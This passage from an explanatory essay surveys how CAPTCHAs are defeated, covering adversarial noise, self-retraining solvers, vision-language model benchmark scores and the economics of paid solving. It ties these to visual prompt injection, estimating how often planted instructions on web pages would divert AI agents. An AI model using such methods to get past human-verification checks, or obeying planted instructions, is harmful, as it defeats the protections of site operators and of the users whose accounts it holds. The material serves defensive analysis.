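A CAPTCHA needs a task that nearly everyone finds easy, whatever their language or education. Recognising everyday objects and understanding speech qualify, but for the same reason they are among the first things people want computers to do. Companies were already spending heavily on both, to sort photographs, take dictation and help cars detect what is on the road. Their progress also made CAPTCHAs built on these tasks easier to break, even if the companies had no interest in CAPTCHAs.

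Von Ahn and colleagues had expected attacks on CAPTCHAs to advance AI, but the attacks on pictures and sound mostly benefited from advances already made. Researchers used tools that others had developed for ordinary commercial or academic purposes. The tests may even have helped to train the kind of system that can solve them. Plesner and colleagues mention a suspicion that Google used people's answers to traffic pictures to help train self-driving cars, which have to recognise the same objects.

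In the 2018 talk *In Deep Trouble*, Polakis looked back on his own attacks that had used commercial services to defeat both image and audio tests. He concluded that telling people from bots with straightforward tasks had apparently become unrealistic. Some designers moved on to puzzles that require reasoning or interaction, while others kept the familiar tasks and tried to make the solver's model fail.

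### Noise aimed at the solver

Sivakorn and colleagues had tried a simple version of this in 2016. They drew a grid of lines over each reCAPTCHA picture, in a colour chosen to stand out for people, and ran their attack on 100 challenges. Its success rate fell to 16% with one tagging tool and 13% with another. The grid didn't work on pictures of animals, because the tools identified it as a cage and still recognised the animal behind it. The researchers considered the lines a temporary fix, since software for cleaning up noisy images already existed.

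An adversarial perturbation can do far more damage with a much smaller change. An image classifier's error is usually called its loss, which is high when the model gives the wrong label. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the loss. The perturbation δ changes all the pixels at once in the directions that increase the loss, each by no more than a limit ε. Salman and Bicakci used ε = 4/255, so no colour value moved by more than four steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice.

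The difficulty is that δ depends on the model. If a second model g receives the same altered picture, its loss changes by approximately

L_g(x + δ) − L_g(x) ≈ ∇L_g(x) · δ

where x is the original picture and ∇L_g is the gradient of the second model. The change is large only if g's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient used to compute δ.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels that all matter equally. In the targeted model, all 10,000 small changes push towards an error, so their effects add up. In a completely unrelated model, about half would push towards an error and half away from it, so they would mostly cancel, typically leaving a net effect of around 100 pixels' worth, or 1% of the original. Real models are seldom completely unrelated, especially if they learned from similar pictures, so perturbations often carry over to some extent.

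In 2017, Osadchy and colleagues built an image CAPTCHA called DeepCAPTCHA on such perturbations, which they designed to resist removal by image filters. But Plesner and colleagues argue that the method has to be tuned to each classifier. That is difficult for a website, which does not usually know which classifiers its attackers use.

*Text Captcha Is Dead?* (2020) describes advCAPTCHA, a system that added computed noise to text images on an online platform with nearly a billion users. The platform already scored visitors for risk, and it served the altered images to those who looked like attackers. The system then used their answers to learn about the solver and adjust the noise in later images. The study reports a significant fall in attackers' success rates. This is good evidence that computed noise can work against real attackers, at least while the operator adapts faster than they do.

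Attackers can adapt too. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective uses of adversarial perturbations, notes that attackers may deliberately remove the perturbation from an image, solvers can retrain or change strategy, and routine image processing may weaken the perturbation by accident. It recommends that future studies test against solvers that adapt and gather evidence from long-term operation.

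### A solver that learns from the noise

Salman and Bicakci simulated a year of this contest. Their solver combined two models. Plesner and colleagues' small classifier labels a square of the grid in about 4 milliseconds. An openly available VLM with seven billion parameters takes 225 milliseconds, but can recognise objects it was not trained to find in CAPTCHAs. The solver used the VLM's answer if the classifier was less than 70% confident or did not cover the requested object.

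On undisturbed pictures of 16 kinds of object, the small model was right 75.5% of the time, the VLM 80.5% and the combination 85.4%. The VLM's answers could also serve as training labels for the small model, with no person checking them. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about what two puzzles would supply, the small model recognised 96% of the taxis in a small held-out set. For boats, the figure was 48% after five pictures, probably because rowboats and yachts differ so much. Learning a new object also made the model somewhat worse at recognising the old ones.

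The researchers then acted as a CAPTCHA operator who knew about the small model but not the VLM. They computed a separate perturbation for each picture. The small model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 0%, while the VLM's accuracy on the same pictures fell from 78.7% to 75.0%.

This resembles an agent behind a filter. The small specialised model failed completely, while a general VLM of the kind that runs agents lost less than four percentage points. If the small model had been the filter and the VLM the agent, the noise would have opened a very large detector gap while changing the picture little for a person.

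The VLM could still label the altered pictures, so the solver could retrain the small model on those labels. Retraining on nearly 11,000 samples raised the small model's accuracy on altered pictures from 0% to 65.0%, compared with 71.0% when the researchers supplied perfect labels. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,800 or so samples. Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 83% to about 73%.

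In the year-long simulation, the operator computed new perturbations each month and the solver retrained on the results. The operator could copy the solver's starting model, data and training procedure, and used this copy to design the next attack. It could not see the VLM's labels. The researchers varied whether it could also reproduce the order in which the solver went through its training examples, and compared the VLM's labels with perfect ones. The averages over 12 months were:

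| Source of labels | Operator can copy the training order | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | Yes | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| Perfect labels | No | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| VLM, about 70% correct | Yes | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| VLM, about 70% correct | No | 58.9% | 62.3% |

The small model recovered every month, though never to its original 83%. Surprisingly, the VLM's mistakes helped it. An operator with the right labels and training order could build a near-copy of the solver, so perturbations computed on the copy worked well on the original. The VLM's errors changed the solver's training in ways the operator could not predict. At the end of the year, the alignment between the gradients of the operator's model and the solver was 0.42 for the near-copy and 0.02 when the solver was trained on VLM labels, where 0 means no alignment. Keeping the training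 order secret had a similar effect, reducing the alignment to 0.07.

The solver could also send squares it was uncertain about to the VLM during an attack. With VLM labels and a training order that the operator could copy, this raised average accuracy before retraining from 58.2% to 70.2%.

The operator in this simulation computed the noise against another model, so the 75% doesn't show how well the VLM would withstand noise computed against it. An operator who suspected that the solver was using a VLM could target that instead, but would have to guess which one or find a perturbation that works on many. Until then, the solver could get mostly correct labels from the VLM each time the operator changed the noise.

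## What current AI models can and cannot solve

A vision-language model can attempt any test that appears on its screen, so researchers have recently tested general models on both old and new CAPTCHA designs. The leading models now read ordinary distorted text almost perfectly, but they still fail on many pictures and puzzles that people find easy. Only some of those failures come from limits in what the models can see.

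### Ordinary distorted text

*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on CAPTCHAs from real websites, with 30 images of each type. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 77% of the plainest text images, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 73%. Overlapping letters and added noise reduced the rates to 37% and 23%, still far above the 1% at which researchers usually call a scheme broken.

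In June 2026, *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models as agents on ten types of CAPTCHA. On the type that requires reading a short distorted code and typing it in, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, and Grok-4 scored 98%. The two studies used different images, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but it leaves little doubt that models have improved.

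The other three models scored lower, with MiniMax-M2.7 at 83%, Qwen-Max at 56% and GLM-5V at 42%. These figures may understate how well the models can read. GLM-5V's score rose to 78% when Song and colleagues put the same kind of test on a cluttered web page. Clutter can't make a code easier to read, so chance or something other than reading ability must have lowered the model's score on the clean page.

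### Puzzles that need more than reading

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) left distorted text out of its benchmark because simple models could solve it. The benchmark has 225 puzzles of 20 newer types, such as dragging a piece into a gap, clicking icons in a given order or counting objects. People passed 93.3% of the time. The best agent, running on OpenAI's o3, passed 40.0% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 25.0%.

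Each agent went through every type once, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%. o3's score of 40% therefore probably means it solved 8 of 20 puzzles, in which case its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even the top of that range is well below the human score.

The HLL results from a year later help to show which part of a puzzle causes the trouble. These are the success rates of the three best models on six of the ten types:

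| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a distorted code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Select all pictures of one category | 98% | 73% | 98% |
| Drag a slider to close a gap | 69% | 92% | 98% |
| Rearrange a board to get five in a row | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Swap tiles to restore a picture | 37% | 54% | 97% |
| Click icons in a given order | 25% | 28% | 56% |

Across all ten puzzle types, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Song and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how these scores compare with human performance on the same puzzles.

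All three models read the code perfectly, but none scored above 56% on clicking icons in order. That task requires an agent to find several small symbols, remember which ones it has already clicked, and hit each one accurately. Song and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that the weakest models misread text or pictures. Mid-range models often found the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place. The strongest models mostly failed when they had to keep track of an order or of a puzzle that changed with each move.

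A harder version of the slider isolates precision, because it has a smaller handle and accepts less error, but the picture is no harder to make out. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 98% to 65%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92% to zero.

*CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemini 3 Pro. The model found the picture in which the darts added up to a given number in 89% of cases, which takes careful looking. But it never clicked a set of icons in the right order, and it placed a sliding puzzle piece correctly only 3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 clicked the icons correctly in 72% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro may have been bad at giving exact positions on the screen, since it could evidently see fine detail.

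Some tests also check how the agent arrived at its answer. Song and colleagues added such a check to eight of their puzzle types. It rejected, for example, drags that jumped from one point to another and series of clicks that all landed at nearly the same offset from the centre of their targets. Claude Opus 4.6's average on these types fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 71.3% to 45.0%. An agent can fail this check by clicking too precisely, so the drop is not evidence of a gap in perception.

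Song and colleagues allowed up to 20 minutes per puzzle, far longer than a real site would normally allow, so some of the successes they recorded might not have counted on a live page. Ding and colleagues gave people one minute per attempt.

Finally, a model may decline to try, or may stop to check with the user first, as OpenAI's guide requires. A benchmark with no user present could record this caution as a failure. Song and colleagues describe eight kinds of failure, and refusal is not one of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately, though it used harmless everyday questions instead of CAPTCHAs. Refusals made up 3% of failures, all from Anthropic's models.

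Most of these weaknesses offer no protection against visual prompt injection. An agent that can't drag a slider accurately may still read the sentence printed beside it. The attacker only needs the agent to read an instruction and do something it already does well, such as following a link. The agent has no one-minute deadline, and nobody checks whether its mouse moves like a person's. A low score on a CAPTCHA benchmark is therefore relevant to the safety of degraded text only to the extent that the models failed because they couldn't see what was in the image.

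### Where seeing still fails

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published a test made up of questions that people find easy. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and 316 of the questions include an image. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people solved its first question. They also kept only questions that at least one of several models available in mid-2026 had answered incorrectly. They then gave the test to 18 models, most of them newer.

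The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, led by GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%. A single person working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the first questions right. On average, the best models no longer trail people on this test, but people and models make different mistakes. Reading text in images and counting objects, which are among the easiest tasks for people, are among the hardest for models.

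About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The largest groups were mistakes about position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the causes, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed nearly the same share to perception. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions had images, but perception was still clearly the main weakness.

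More reasoning helped little with images. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort and measured how often it got all four variants of a question right on every one of four tries. Lowering the effort cut this share from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks, probably because reasoning can only use what the model has already extracted from the image. The models had no tools in this test, so an agent that can zoom in might correct some of these errors.

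Two other recent tests also suggest that models struggle with perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual judgments, sorted 8,573 wrong first answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring something the picture did not show directly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap between people and models on 85 puzzles that require searching an image piece by piece, such as to count connected shapes. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1%.

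*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best current evidence that models struggle with text in particular. Its 2,876 questions include only those that three people had all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries, but only 45.3% of those that asked what a piece of text said. For 37% of these text questions, no model in a slightly earlier set of eight gave a right answer on any try.

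Su and colleagues found some text that people could read but none of the tested models could. Their results do not show how common such text is, because they removed questions that models already found easy. People also had an advantage because they could zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized copies.

In one example, a jagged speech bubble contained the misspelt word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models all read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. They had apparently replaced the actual letters with a word that fitted the context. This leads to wrong answers in a CAPTCHA with random letters, but in an ordinary sentence it probably helps a model make out partly illegible words, much as a spelling check helped an older program read Slashdot's CAPTCHAs. An agent might therefore understand a hidden instruction in blurred text without identifying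 every letter.

How often a model has to succeed also depends on who is relying on it. Kelly and colleagues designed their test for users who need an answer to be right every time. By that standard, the best five models averaged only 85.8% on groups of four questions, with four tries at each question. But a developer who relies on an agent being unable to read something has to worry about a single success. Given four tries at one question, the same five models were right at least once on 97% to 98% of the questions. Unreliable vision therefore does little to stop an attacker who can show the agent the same message repeatedly.

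### Words hidden in larger patterns

Some designers now hide letters in the overall pattern of an image instead of distorting them. Ding and colleagues built such a CAPTCHA with an image generator, which draws a scene, such as a forest, so that the light and dark areas also form a word or a familiar object. People tend to notice the hidden shape after looking at the picture as a whole. The visitor then picks the right description from four options, some of which describe only the forest, in great detail.

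Of 23 people, 20 passed the CAPTCHA on the first attempt. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose a planted wrong answer on all 30 test images. Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time, so the design misled the models. Such predictable mistakes are a poor basis for security because an attacker who knows which answers are planted can rule them out.

The models' failure on this kind of image depended heavily on the image's size. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, June 2025) tested 11 models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 112 pictures made with a similar technique. Half of the pictures contained hidden text, and no model could read it in more than one of those 56. Telling the models what the hidden words were and asking whether they could see them barely helped.

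The researchers then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels. With no extra training, the same models read between 91% and 100% of the hidden text. Even LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, reached 91%. Li and colleagues think fine texture had dominated the information the models extracted from the full-size pictures. Shrinking removed the texture and left the large letters, much as stepping back from the picture does for a person.

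These models could recognise the letters after a routine resizing of the image, but tests at full size alone would have suggested that they could not read such text at all. This is a serious problem for any defence whose only evidence is that a model failed to read something in one format. Agents also receive screenshots at different sizes and zoom levels, so the format may change even when nobody is attacking the defence.

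ASCII art, which forms large letters out of small keyboard characters, appears to cause models similar difficulty. In April 2026, *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) tested models on 500 random strings of 7 to 15 characters, drawn in more than 50 styles and presented both as typed characters and as images. Most of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, never got a whole string right. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so in 0.16% of the image tests.

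A model can score near zero on a CAPTCHA and still read many of the characters. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's answers were, on average, 55% similar to the correct strings. If a model read each character correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, it would get an entire 11-character string right about 0.14% of the time (0.55¹¹), which is very close to Gemini's actual score. This comparison is rough, because similarity is not quite the same as accuracy per character. A CAPTCHA can reject an answer with one wrong letter, but a planted instruction may still work if the model misses several letters and guesses them from context.

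Typed ASCII art poses an additional obstacle because a language model receives text as a sequence of chunks called tokens, in which characters that line up vertically on a screen may be far apart. GPT-5.2's answers were 13% similar to the correct strings when the art was given as typed characters and 28% similar when it was given as images. Chong considered the strings easy for people to read but did not test this. He saw no fundamental reason for ASCII art to be hard for vision models, and expected further training to solve the problem.

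Chong's sound test was less effective. Models heard a question, sometimes with café noise, random noise or other voices over it, and chose one of five answers, so guessing would score 20%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 75% on clean recordings, 59% with random noise, 50% with café noise and 48% with overlapping speech. The weakest model, GPT Audio Mini, fell from 46% to between 20% and 27%. Models gave many wrong answers even on clean recordings, so some of the errors came from the questions, not the noise. This test had no human baseline either.

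### What training changes

All the scores so far come from models with no training for the specific test. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues showed how much targeted training can change these scores. They wrote a program that generates eight types of CAPTCHA based on real commercial designs, and used it to make 16,000 training puzzles. Fifty volunteers tried to tell the program's puzzles from real screenshots and were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

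The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model that is small by current standards. They trained it to imitate correct solutions to half of the puzzles, then used reinforcement learning on the other half, in which the model tries different actions and receives a reward for the ones that work. For the two hardest types, they also rewarded it for drawing boxes around the parts of the image that mattered. The program had placed every object, so it could check the boxes without human help.

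The small trained model solved 82.9% of 1,600 new puzzles, compared with 47.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best commercial model tested without this training. It also beat the best commercial score on six of the eight puzzle types. In one type, the solver had to find an object facing the same way as a reference picture. The trained model got 86.0% of these right, compared with 50.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5% for GPT-5.

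Wang and colleagues do not report Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score before training, so the exact improvement is unknown. It was probably large, since a version trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating solutions reached only 25.6%.

The model could also solve puzzles from other sources, though less accurately. It solved 71 of 100 CAPTCHAs that the researchers had collected from live websites. On 151 puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld, it scored 66.2%, compared with 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A version trained only to imitate solutions scored 68.1% on the researchers' own new puzzles but 29.8% on the ones from Open CaptchaWorld, apparently because it had learned what the training puzzles looked like more than how to solve them.

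The model also succeeded much more often when it found the relevant parts of the image. It solved 16% of puzzles when it marked fewer than a fifth of those parts, and about 90% when it marked more than three-fifths. Some puzzles may have been easier both to mark and to solve, so this doesn't prove that finding more of the parts caused the success. But it fits with the other evidence that perception was often the weak point, and suggests that training can improve perception.

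CAPTCHAs are unusually vulnerable to this kind of training because a computer generates and grades them. Anyone who can reproduce the generator gets an unlimited supply of puzzles with correct answers. Ye and colleagues used this property against distorted text in 2018, and ASCII art is even easier to produce. Chong's program took about a hundredth of a second per string. If every current model fails a new puzzle, that may only be because nobody has yet had a reason to train one on it.

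Blurred or shrunken text is just as easy to generate with known answers, since a program only has to degrade ordinary text. Here, though, an attacker who plants instructions on a web page can't retrain somebody else's agent, but the agent's developer can and has good reasons to. People want agents that can read small print, poor scans and crowded screens, and a developer who starts blurring screenshots for safety will want the agent to keep working on them. Training the agent to read legitimate text in these conditions would also make the attacker's text easier for it to read.

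## How long CAPTCHA schemes lasted, and what counts as broken

Most CAPTCHA schemes lasted only a few years before somebody published a way to solve them. Guerar, Verderame and colleagues (2021), in *Gotta CAPTCHA ’Em All*, drew up a timeline of 77 schemes, with the year each one appeared and, where researchers had broken it, the year they did so. For 28 of the text, picture and sound schemes, the survey gives a creation year and cites a dated attack. The intervals between those two years are as follows:

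| Kind of test | Schemes | Median time to a published attack | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 13 | 3 years | 0 to 8 years |
| Pictures | 12 | 2 years | 0 to 5 years |
| Sound | 3 | 0 years | all 0 years |

An interval of zero means that the attack came out in the same calendar year as the scheme. Fifteen of the 28 schemes fell within two years, and none lasted longer than eight. These are some of the examples in *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All*:

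| Scheme | Task | Created | Attack published | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZ-Gimpy | Type one distorted word | 2000 | 2003 | 92% |
| Megaupload | Type four overlapping characters | 2010 | 2010 | 78% |
| 3DCAPTCHA | Type characters drawn in three dimensions | 2006 | 2014 | 58% |
| Asirra | Pick out the cats | 2007 | 2008 | 10.3% |
| Avatar CAPTCHA | Pick out computer-drawn faces | 2012 | 2012 | 99% |
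| KeyCAPTCHA | Drag three pieces into a picture | 2010 | 2015 | 20% |
| Audio reCAPTCHA | Type ten spoken digits | 2017 | 2017 | 85.15% |

### What the dates leave out

These intervals are rough, and they cover only schemes that somebody broke, which makes the typical lifetime look shorter than it was. But an unbroken scheme isn't necessarily a strong one. In 2021 nobody had bypassed any of the CAPTCHAs that use a phone's motion sensors, for example by asking the user to tilt the device, but Guerar and colleagues also found no study of how secure they were.

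Publication dates can make CAPTCHA schemes seem to have lasted longer than they did, because spammers don't usually write papers about the schemes they break. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought a copy of Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums. They confirmed that its October 2008 version could solve the default CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. At least two of the packages soon got new CAPTCHAs that defeated it, and by mid-2010 Xrumer could solve the default CAPTCHA of only one package.

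One name can also cover several different tests. Going by the academic record, the text version of reCAPTCHA lasted from 2008 until Google's network read it in 2013. But when Motoyama and colleagues tested a solver that had become public in December 2009, it solved 18% of the images then in use. By late January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its images, and the solver's developer had still not caught up that June. So one version of reCAPTCHA failed years before 2013, though the Stanford tool could not break a later version in 2011.

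Popular schemes attract more effort from attackers and researchers. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) found reCAPTCHA on 68 of 200 leading websites, far more than any other kind. All three sound schemes in the calculation are versions of reCAPTCHA, and its popularity may partly explain why they were broken so quickly. 3DCAPTCHA may have lasted eight years only because few people tried to break it.

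Some tests failed even though the intended task was still hard for machines. Minteye showed a picture twisted into a swirl and asked the visitor to move a slider until it looked normal. Swirling a picture lengthens its edges, so an attacker added up the edge lengths at each slider position and chose the position with the lowest total. Another program broke Capy, which asks visitors to drag a jigsaw piece into place, by using JPEG compression to measure how smoothly the picture continued across the piece. It succeeded 65.1% of the time without recognising anything in the picture.

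Guerar and colleagues point out that attacks like these avoid the underlying AI problem, contrary to what von Ahn and colleagues had expected. Such shortcuts broke at least five of the 12 picture schemes. The two-year median for picture schemes therefore partly reflects careless design, and machine vision may have taken longer to catch up than that median suggests.

### Why the threshold for "broken" is so low

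Researchers usually call a CAPTCHA scheme broken once a program can solve it 1% of the time. In their 2005 paper, Chellapilla and colleagues wanted a much stricter limit of one success in 10,000 attempts (0.01%), and warned that 1% might be too high where failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker.

They based the stricter figure on the cost of hiring human solvers. They estimated that paying someone to solve the sign-up test for a free email account would add at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each spam message. A message was worth at least 0.0025 cents to the spammer, and often five to ten times that. Most spammers could therefore already afford human solvers, so the test only had to keep programs from being cheaper.

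If a program spends c on each attempt and succeeds with probability p, each success costs it c/p on average. When people charge h per solved test, the program is the more expensive choice only if

c/p > h, or p < c/h

If one attempt by a program costs one ten-thousandth of what a person charges to solve a CAPTCHA, hiring people is cheaper only when the program fails more than 9,999 times in 10,000. The success rate the program needs is this low because computing is cheap compared with even the worst-paid human work.

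Bursztein and colleagues considered a threshold of 0.01% too ambitious, since random guessing does better on some tests. (One jigsaw CAPTCHA in the survey by Guerar and colleagues gives a random guess a 6.66% chance.) They also noted that websites usually limit the number of attempts from one internet address. They settled on 1% and recommended testing a solver on at least 1,000 new images, so that it has to solve at least ten to reach the threshold and can't get there with one easy image.

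Limits on attempts help, but an attacker can use many addresses. According to Motoyama and colleagues, many forums block an address after five to seven failures. With five attempts per address, a program that succeeds 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting in at least once. An attacker with 1,000 addresses can expect to get in from about 49 of them. With a 0.01% success rate, the same attacker would have about a 39% chance of getting in from at least one of them.

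### One success in many attempts

The figure of 4.9% comes from a simple formula. A program that passes with probability p will fail k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of passing at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
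| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt independently succeeds with a small probability p, an attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1/p attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance.

The same calculation applies to an agent that repeatedly reads hostile pages. Suppose an agent reads 200 pages a day, one page in 50 contains a planted instruction, and each planted instruction has a 1% chance of working. The agent reads 120 hostile pages in a month, so the chance that at least one diverts it is about 70%. Cutting the success rate to 0.01% would reduce this to 1.2%. But 1,000 such agents run by one company would read 4,000 hostile pages a day, and even at 0.01% there would be a one in three chance that at least one instruction worked on any given day.

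CAPTCHA thresholds are also a poor guide to the attack success rate an agent's owner can accept. A website can tolerate a program that passes its CAPTCHA 1% of the time because one extra spam account does little harm. But an agent with access to its user's email or bank account could do serious damage the first time an attack succeeds.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is fairly realistic for a CAPTCHA that draws a new random image each time. Chellapilla and colleagues note that some images will be easier than others, but the average success rate still gives the right answer if every attempt uses a new random image.

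An agent may see the same page many times, and the outcomes of those visits can be far from independent. If 1% of planted instructions always work on a certain model and the other 99% never do, an agent that visits one hostile page 100 times has only a 1% chance of following its instruction, compared with a 63% chance of following at least one if it visits 100 different hostile pages. Models vary somewhat from run to run, so the actual risk from 100 visits to one page is probably between 1% and 63%.

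Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 identical agents open one hostile page and all respond alike, there is a 99% chance that none follows the instruction and a 1% chance that all do. The formula predicts about ten diverted agents almost every time. It gets the average right, but overstates the chance of any incident and greatly understates how bad the worst incident could be.

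An adaptive attacker who publishes only a version that already works breaks the assumption in a more damaging way, because the success rate per page may then be close to 100% instead of 1%. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. A website receives every wrong answer to its CAPTCHA and can block the sender, but an agent that ignores a planted instruction may leave no sign that anyone attacked it.

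### People against programs

Designers could lower a program's success rate by adding more distortion, if people could still pass. To see how well people do on current tests, Searles and colleagues had 1,000 people each solve ten CAPTCHAs of different types. Seven were live versions from the companies that supply them, and three were distorted-text tests that the researchers had downloaded and served themselves. They compared the results with the fastest attacks they could find in earlier papers:

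| Test | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest sliding puzzle | 28–30 s | not available | 5.3 s | 96% |

The programs were more accurate than people wherever the study could compare accuracy, and usually faster, though the two were close on reCAPTCHA's pictures. The comparison is less direct than it looks in the table, because the programs' figures come from separate papers that often used different images.

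The accuracy figures for people on distorted text are probably too low. The researchers measured how often at least two of the three people who saw an image gave the same answer. Average agreement was 65%, or 85% ignoring capitalization. Even 85% is well below the 99.8% that Google's network had reached on single reCAPTCHA words a decade earlier.

Making the tests harder would mostly hurt people. On hCaptcha, human accuracy fell from 81.4% on the easy setting to 70.6% on the difficult one. Chellapilla and colleagues had measured the same problem in 2005 by gradually adding small ripples to letters. People read the letters very well up to level 45 and very badly from level 70, while a neural network misread only 3.5% of characters at level 80. The network had trained on 90,000 characters with that distortion and received them one at a time, while people read strings of eight, but an attacker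 could give a program the same advantages.

Thick lines drawn through the letters did more to stop the network, which misread 34% of characters at the highest density. At that density, the lines covered so much of each letter that people couldn't read many of them either. Chellapilla and colleagues described the range of difficulty that was easy for people but hard for programs as a "sweet spot" that might not exist for some tests. They expected it to shrink as computers improved, since people were unlikely to get better at reading distorted letters.

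Visitors also give up. In a second study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants (30%) left before finishing, even though they were being paid. People who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as people who had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. Participants faced ten CAPTCHAs in a row, so a single one on a real website presumably drives away fewer people. Still, the site loses genuine visitors to an annoyance that doesn't deter programs.

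### Paying people to solve the tests

An attacker can also get past a CAPTCHA by paying people to solve it. The attacker's software sends the test to a worker and submits the worker's answer to the website. The test then fails to keep the attacker out, even though the gap between human and machine perception may not have narrowed.

Motoyama and colleagues traced paid CAPTCHA solving back to a September 2006 report of an advertisement for a full-time solver, which drew bids of about $10 per 1,000 tests. By 2010, solving services charged as little as $1 per 1,000 because they had recruited workers in countries with very low wages. In 2012, Krebs on Security described workers solving CAPTCHAs for pennies a day, and concluded that the tests would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as such labour was available.

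Some attackers got CAPTCHAs solved without paying. Koobface, a network of infected computers, showed its victims CAPTCHAs disguised as a Microsoft system task and used their answers. Motoyama and colleagues thought this method played only a small part in the market because it was annoying and easy to notice.

In 2010, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was often cheaper than using software. Motoyama and colleagues considered a solver that costs $10,000 to develop and is right 30% of the time. If workers charge $0.50 per 1,000 tests, the same $10,000 would buy 20 million correct answers. The software would need more than 65 million attempts to match that, and the website would probably notice and change its test long before then. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automated solvers but they stopped working too quickly.

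On this evidence, Motoyama and colleagues argued that careful websites had largely won against software solvers. A website could easily switch to a new CAPTCHA, while the attacker had to pay a skilled programmer to write a new solver. That was a reasonable conclusion in 2010, and it helps explain why sites kept using schemes that academics had already broken. But the conclusion depended on the cost of each new solver. If a solver costs $100 instead of $10,000, it pays for itself after 200,000 correct answers instead of 20 million. General models that can read a new test without special training may bring that cost close to zero.

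### When raising the cost is enough

Defenders of CAPTCHAs can accept all this and reply that a test doesn't have to stop every attacker. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about the study of solving services, quotes the study's conclusion that CAPTCHAs add "friction to the attacker’s business model". A website can use them to discourage casual abuse and save more expensive or intrusive checks for the remaining attackers. According to the same passage, CAPTCHAs become less efficient at this over time.

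Whether the added cost deters an attacker depends on what the attack earns. At $1 per 1,000 solved tests, posting a million spam comments costs $1,000. A spammer who expects to make $500 from them will give up, but someone who can resell a single concert ticket at a $50 profit will hardly notice a tenth of a cent. Because the attacker has to pay for every success, CAPTCHAs are most useful against attacks that need huge numbers of successes, each worth very little.

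An attacker who plants text for agents may pay only once. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find an image that diverts a certain agent half the time, and each diverted agent is worth $10 to the attacker. The attacker recovers the cost after 200 visits. Doubling the search cost would only raise that to 400. A higher cost could still deter the attacker if every target required a new search, or if a diverted agent could do so little that the attack was never worth $1,000.

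## Blurring, shrinking or compressing what an agent sees

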